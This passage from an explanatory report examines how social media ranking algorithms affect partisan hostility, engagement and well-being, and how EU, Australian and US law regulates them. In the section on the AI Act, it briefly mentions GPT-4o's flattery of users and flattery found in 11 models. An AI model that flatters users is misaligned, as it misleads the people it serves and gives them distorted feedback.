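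A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. It marked a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts participants saw met this threshold. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched participants' politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, which kept X's ordinary order.

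| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while browsing | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while browsing | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while browsing | −3.68 | +4.38 |

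The researchers measured warmth and emotions on scales from 0 to 100. They estimated that the changes in warmth after the study equal about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected, which makes the results more convincing. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

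The effects are small and the estimates imprecise. The rise in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the study, when the effect on emotions was already undetectable. They recruited only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the samples were too small to rule out a loss that a company would care about.

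*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 participants. The first moved constructive posts up and moved insults and outrage down. The second added posts from credible news organisations. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth promoted constructive posts without demoting hostile ones, and the fifth showed politicians or groups acting against political stereotypes.

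Taken together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warm towards their own. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. This undermines the assumption that a healthier feed must reduce engagement, at least on X.

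The rankings also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse but had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The study tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had affected none of them, ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. The result for hostility is only just significant at that level. It is more credible because all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, which matches the direction Piccardi and colleagues found.

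The researchers suspect that six months was long enough for users to adjust to the new feeds. But the experiment couldn't show how creators would adapt, because no politician will change tone for fewer than 10,000 people scattered across three platforms. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate what would happen if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. They expect a larger effect, since creators would have a reason to be constructive. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the software rates as constructive.

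### Ranking by signals other than engagement

The simplest alternative is to ask people about some posts and train a model to predict their answers for the rest. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and misinformation received 12 per cent fewer views. But these predictions can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers.

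Platforms can also use signs of dislike. When Facebook ranked posts partly by how likely users were to dismiss them with the small X in the corner, inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

A more ambitious idea, bridging-based ranking, favours posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of. A simple version uses

score = the lower of the two sides' approval rates

Suppose 90 per cent of the left and 20 per cent of the right approve of post A, while half of each side approves of post B. Post A has the higher average approval, at 55 per cent against 50, but post B ranks higher under a rule that scores each post by the lower of its two approval rates, because it scores 50 and post A scores 20.

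Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be better, with more respectful language and less engagement with bullying. Twitter used the same principle to select notes that users write to correct misleading posts, and its researchers found that the selected notes were more helpful. These findings show that approval from a mixed audience is a useful sign of quality, but they don't show that a feed built on it would reduce hostility.

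In the most direct test, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking based on predicted approval from both parties had no statistically significant effect on hostility and reduced time spent on X. Only 1,433 people received it, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The ranking also used a language model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would like, rather than real people's approval.

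People could manipulate such a ranking with fake accounts. If 20 of 100 right-wing raters approve of post A, its supporters could create 60 accounts that pose as right-wing and approve of it. The right's approval rate would rise to 80 out of 160, or 50 per cent, enough to match post B. Eckles and colleagues observed groups coordinating to push political hashtags onto Twitter's trending list during India's 2019 election. Platforms can limit the influence of suspicious accounts, but then they have to decide which accounts are genuine.

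A ranking that rewards agreement between opposing groups could also fail without any cheating. A post about an injustice may deserve attention because one side doesn't want to hear about it. Two large camps may also share a dislike of a small minority. A ranking that compared only factions within Myanmar's Buddhist majority would not have protected the Rohingya.

Removing toxic content can also harm users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments from some of their 664 participants for six weeks. In this treated group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect. The treated group also became lonelier, and the effect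 was larger among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest that hiding a friend's angry post also removes contact with the friend.

This result seems to conflict with that of Piccardi and colleagues, whose participants felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts. But momentary anger differs from anxiety over several weeks, and Piccardi and colleagues moved posts down instead of deleting them. The anxiety result comes from a fairly small sample and needs replication. Still, it is a good reason to measure the side effects of a remedy as carefully as those of the original ranking.

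*Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), written partly by people who work on Instagram's policies, argues that critics underestimate these difficulties. It defends engagement as one of the most direct signs of what people value, and points out problems with each alternative. Surveys reach few people, and a model may generalise wrongly from them. Ranking by topic can keep showing baby videos to parents who have lost interest. It is hard to find enough human editors, and they disagree about quality. A chronological feed can contain more untrustworthy news.

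Few users use the controls they are given, so giving them more control is a limited solution. Meta found that 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on their posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35 per cent left it hidden when that was the default. Whoever controls the algorithm therefore still influences what users do by choosing the default.

Arcamona and colleagues have a reason to defend their employer, but most of these problems are real. They also write that Instagram does not aim to keep people on the app for as long as possible. Iyer agrees that companies use signals besides engagement and employ many people who care about quality, but says engagement still dominates ranking. Both accounts can be true, since a ranking formula may contain hundreds of terms and still depend mostly on a few.

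### Effects that remain hard to detect

Many of the effects that matter most are small on average. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A common rule of thumb for a simple comparison is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent level, a test needs 6,400 people in each group. An effect of 0.01 requires 160,000 in each group, and all of them must answer the survey. Only the largest platforms can run such tests routinely.

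Rare harms are even harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test of the same reliability would need about 2.4 million people in each group to detect a rise of one-tenth in that share. A company could instead study users it knows to be vulnerable, which would require fewer people but raise difficult questions about consent and privacy. It would also be unethical to expose these users to a version the company suspects is harmful.

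For slow changes in institutions, there may be no control group. All the political parties in a country compete under the same ranking algorithm, and they respond to each other as well as to it. A platform could introduce a new ranking in some countries years before others and compare how the parties' programmes change. But it would have only a few dozen countries to compare, each with its own scandals and recessions, and elections come years apart. Only a very large effect would stand out, and by then the parties would have spent years adapting to the new ranking.

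## Laws that require platforms to assess and reduce their effects

A company that can measure the effects of its algorithm may still choose not to, or keep the results to itself. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits that choice. Every year the largest platforms must assess the harm their services could do, act to reduce it, pay for an independent audit and publish the reports. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has so far fined two online marketplaces for poorly assessing the risks from dangerous goods, but its findings about the design of social media feeds are still preliminary.

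Australia and the United States offer two alternatives to such laws. Australia will make platforms give users a choice of feed, and American courts let people sue a platform after its design has harmed them.

### The yearly cycle

The duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, reviewed the published reports of 23 platforms and two search engines. The platforms include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, as well as online shops, pornography sites and Wikipedia.

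Article 34 requires these companies to identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. It lists four kinds of risk:

- The spread of illegal content.
- Harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression and the rights of the child.
- Harm to public debate, elections and public security.
- Gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

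Much of this list concerns third-order consequences, since elections, for example, affect people who have never used the platform. For every item except illegal content, companies must assess "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so they have to report an effect that nobody could have foreseen only after it happens. They must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

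Article 35 requires a company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, such as testing and changing its recommendation algorithm. The company must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights, so it can't delete every post that might cause trouble.

Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent organisation, at the company's expense. The auditor's opinion on the duties it examines is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to set out what it will do or explain why it will not follow the recommendations.

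Article 40 lets vetted researchers request data that the company does not publish. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and apply through a national regulator. They may use the data only to study systemic risks and the measures against them. A researcher could ask for the results of old A/B tests, for example, but the article gives researchers no right to change the ranking and run a new test.

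Companies must publish their assessments and audit reports, though they may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, which would be €6 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion.

If the DSA had applied in January 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess how its new ranking would affect public debate before launching it. The assessment might still have missed how political parties would respond, which Facebook's staff apparently did not foresee. But by April 2019 its researchers had reported that response, so the next yearly assessment would have had to cover it. Managers could have rejected the proposed fixes, but they would have had to defend that decision to an auditor and a regulator.

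### What the companies published

In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), Liberties and EPD, two European groups that campaign for civil liberties and democracy, examine how the assessments published in November 2025 deal with public debate and elections. The groups found that companies mainly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign propagandists and networks of fake accounts. The companies acknowledged in general terms that their own ranking could contribute to harm, but rarely examined how.

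The assessments contained long lists of safeguards, but Liberties and EPD found no starting levels, outcomes or comparisons for judging whether the safeguards worked. To show that labels on false posts work, for example, a platform would have to report how many people saw such posts before it introduced the labels, how many saw them afterwards, and how many would have seen them without the labels.

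They rated each company on a five-step scale from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" in the middle:

| What the reviewers looked for | Meta | Google | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the platform's own design | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| Attention to public debate beyond elections | Weak | Limited | Weak |
| Data for judging the safeguards | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
| Openness about staff and outside consultation | Weak | Limited | Limited |

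The ratings are the judgement of two campaign groups, but anyone can check whether a published report contains outcome data. The reviewers also noticed that Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although influencers and young people matter far more on Instagram.

The companies have probably already collected much of the missing data through their own A/B tests and holdouts. Some civil society groups told the Board that companies should publish the results of A/B tests on features linked to systemic risks, including recommendation algorithms. These results would be far more informative than a list of policies, though they would not show how creators adapt.

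There is no clear public example of a company discovering a previously unknown effect through one of these assessments. In its 2025 assessment, TikTok listed extended use and "Concentrated Content", which it said may be fine occasionally but problematic "if viewed repeatedly". Zalando, an online fashion shop, described a feedback loop in which its algorithms learn from customers' behaviour and may then keep showing them the same beauty ideals. Zalando deserves credit for considering this second-order consequence, but critics had been pointing out the problems raised by both companies for years.

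Companies may have learned more than they published, but in some cases outsiders clearly identified risks that the companies had left out. The Board says it included risks that companies had not identified if several independent experts corroborated them.

The audits could fill part of the gap, because auditors can examine internal data that the public can't see. But an opinion on whether a company met a legal duty doesn't show outsiders how much its algorithm changes what people do. Research under Article 40 could provide estimates of that effect, but in July 2026 the Board still left the insights from this research to future reports.

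The Board has also avoided telling companies what counts as good work. Under the law, it is supposed to report best practices each year, but its first two reports contain none. The second report warns that companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap, and that offering a tool for managing screen time does not prove that the tool works. TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which hardly changed teenagers' use, supports that warning. Liberties and EPD worry that without clear standards, companies will conclude that small improvements in procedure are enough.

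### What the Commission has decided

The Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by July 2026, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). The table lists the fines and some of the main preliminary findings, which companies can still contest.

| Date | Company | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, among other things | €120 million fine |
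| First half of 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| May 2026 | Temu | Assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Assessment and reduction of the risk from illegal products | €550 million fine |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit hole effect" of its feed | Preliminary finding |
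| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

Temu was the first company the European Commission penalised for a poor risk assessment. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. An independent organisation bought products on Temu and tested them for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had also not properly assessed whether its recommendation algorithm and influencer programme helped illegal products spread.

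AliExpress received a larger fine, about €2.85 for each of its 193 million European users. According to Jahangir, the Commission found that AliExpress had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products, and had paid too little attention to how its recommendations could make those products more visible. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework".

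These cases show that the Commission will punish an assessment that ignores available evidence. They were also easier to prove than a case about a feed would be, because an investigator can order a charger and see whether it fails. There is no equally simple test of whether a ranking made political parties more negative. Automated accounts can record what a feed recommends, but measuring how the recommendations affect people requires an experiment.

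The Commission is now trying to bring such cases. In July 2026 it objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). In November it told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If it confirms these findings, companies will have to change features that keep people watching, which would affect their business far more than another report would.

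The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly assessments. The Commission believes that Meta did not do enough to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk or to let users report them. If that is right, Meta tolerated the harm, and its own assessments will make it harder for the company to claim that it didn't know.

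After a fine, the company must also submit a plan to correct the problem. The Board gives an opinion on the plan before the Commission decides whether to accept it. The Board thought some of X's proposed measures were insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it. The EU also backed Temu's plan in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). The best test of Temu's plan would be to repeat the purchases and see whether fewer chargers fail.

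### Similar duties for AI models

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Under Article 55, the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act does not give vetted researchers a right to data like the one in Article 40 of the DSA.

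It is unclear whether these duties would cover a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health and to society as a whole, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in 11 models, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to those capabilities. A duty to test also helps only if someone thinks of the right test, and OpenAI had no test for flattery before its April 2025 update.

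### Australia's choice of feeds

A government can tell companies to build a particular feature instead of asking them to find risks. On 8 September 2026 the Australian government published a draft law that would make social media platforms ask new and existing users which feed they want as their default. Users could opt in to or out of personalised recommendations, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). The measure is part of a broader "digital duty of care", which requires companies to provide a safe online environment.

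Parliament voted for the plan on 25 November, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The government has announced a 12-month transition, so platforms did not yet have to offer the choice in December 2026. The bill included fines of up to A$109 million, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026).

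Under the plan, users will choose their own default feed, and those who want recommendations can keep them. Some reports wrongly describe this as a switch to chronological feeds by default. Pearlman writes that most experts would have preferred feeds without recommendations unless users asked for them. Evidence on defaults supports the experts if the aim is to move many people off ranked feeds. When Meta tested hiding the number of likes, far more people left it hidden when that was the default than chose to hide it themselves. A question that every user sees should have more effect than a setting in a menu, though the wording and the colour of the buttons could influence the answer.

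Suppose a fifth of Australians opt out, the share who said they would in the 2025 survey of six countries. If they use social media as much as everyone else, creators will still reach four-fifths of their Australian audience through ranked feeds, and many creators also have audiences abroad. Few will have a reason to change what they make, so the law is unlikely to change the supply of posts much.

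People who opt out of algorithmic ranking will probably spend less time on platforms and see less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, as they did in the Facebook experiment. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and other companies have long said engagement falls without ranking, and asks whether less scrolling would be a bad thing. Experiments give little reason to expect a quick change in political opinions, though the choice may matter more for new users, because ranking has not yet influenced whom they follow.

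### Liability in the United States

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's addiction to social media. It decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young people without concern for their well-being (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The damages were $6 million (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

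A $6 million award is trivial for companies of this size, but the verdict could encourage others to sue, and a thousand similar awards would cost $6 billion. The threat of such costs could change a company's decisions even if no regulator reads its risk assessment.

Lawsuits can address harms that are too rare for an ordinary A/B test to detect, because a jury only has to decide what happened to one person. They can also uncover internal documents, such as those about TikTok's screen-time prompt. But a single person has no control group, so jurors must decide whether a design caused an illness that the person might have developed anyway. The families suing OpenAI face the same difficulty.

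Liability is least suited to third-order consequences. If a ranking leads parties to adopt more extreme policies, millions of voters each suffer a small harm that none of them could prove in court. American law may also shield platforms from liability for some features, as Section 230 did for Facebook's recommendations in the Myanmar case. Other courts may have to decide which features count as publishing and which as product design.

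### Paperwork, silence and side effects

Risk assessments can turn into paperwork. Liberties and EPD concluded that the second round of assessments was a "consolidation rather than a step in a learning process". They found that companies had refined their procedures without explaining more clearly what their algorithms do.

Sarah K (2026) is more optimistic. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, she argues that the Commission now expects companies to use outside evidence. For instance, in a preliminary finding about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". The fines for Temu and AliExpress support her view, but both companies are online shops. Until the Commission concludes a case about a feed, social media companies can't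 know how much evidence it will demand, and some may continue to supply as little as possible.

The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by asking for specific measurements. For each major ranking change, a platform could report the result of its A/B test, the result from a holdout group a year later, and any change in what creators post. These figures would still miss effects that nobody thought to measure, but an auditor could check them more easily than a general statement about the company's commitment to safety.

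Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* that reformers should begin with a model of a good platform, instead of only trying to prevent particular harms. A feed could pass every test for illegal content and addiction and still do nothing for public debate. But people disagree about what a good feed is, and a government that decided for them would have a great deal of power over what they read.

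Liability can discourage companies from studying harm. Suppose two companies have the same feature, and one finds that it makes some teenagers sleep badly. If a family sues that company, the family's lawyers can show the jury the research, whereas the company that never studied the feature has no such document. Much of what is known about Facebook and OpenAI comes from staff who investigated problems and wrote down what they found, and executives at other companies may have concluded that such memos are dangerous.

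The DSA partly solves this problem because it also penalizes companies for not investigating. Temu, for example, was fined for failing to find out how dangerous the products on its site were. A court can also hold a company negligent for not investigating an obvious risk. Still, a company that must study a harm can choose a method too weak to find it, such as a two-week test with a few thousand users. Legislators could prevent plaintiffs from using research that a company did in good faith, but this would take away some of the best evidence of what the company knew. It seems better to require companies to do the research and to use methods that outsiders can check.

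Rules can also have unintended effects. Since December 2025, platforms in Australia have risked fines of up to A$54.6 million if they fail to keep children under 16 from having accounts. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) reports that before the ban, only one in four young people planned to stop using social media. Some shared tips for evading the ban, such as making a double chin to fool software that estimates age. These plans don't show how many children got round it. But a similar rule in Europe could push teenagers to services with fewer than 45 million European users, where Articles 34 and 35 do not apply.

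EFF, an American digital rights group, has warned that the DSA's broad categories of risk invite politicisation. A government could call its critics' posts a threat to public debate, and a cautious company might remove them. According to *Australian Digital Care of Duty bill set to become law* (2026), critics of the Australian law make a similar complaint about the word "harmful" and the minister's power to add rules. Article 35 of the DSA offers some protection by requiring companies to consider free expression, but users often can't tell when an algorithm has made a lawful post less visible.

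Governments can test their rules much as companies test their algorithms. Researchers at Stanford University are working with the Australian government to evaluate the ban for under-16s. The new choice of feeds would be easier to study, because platforms could first offer it to a random tenth of Australian users and compare them with the rest for six months. This would measure how the choice affects the users who receive it, but not how creators would respond.
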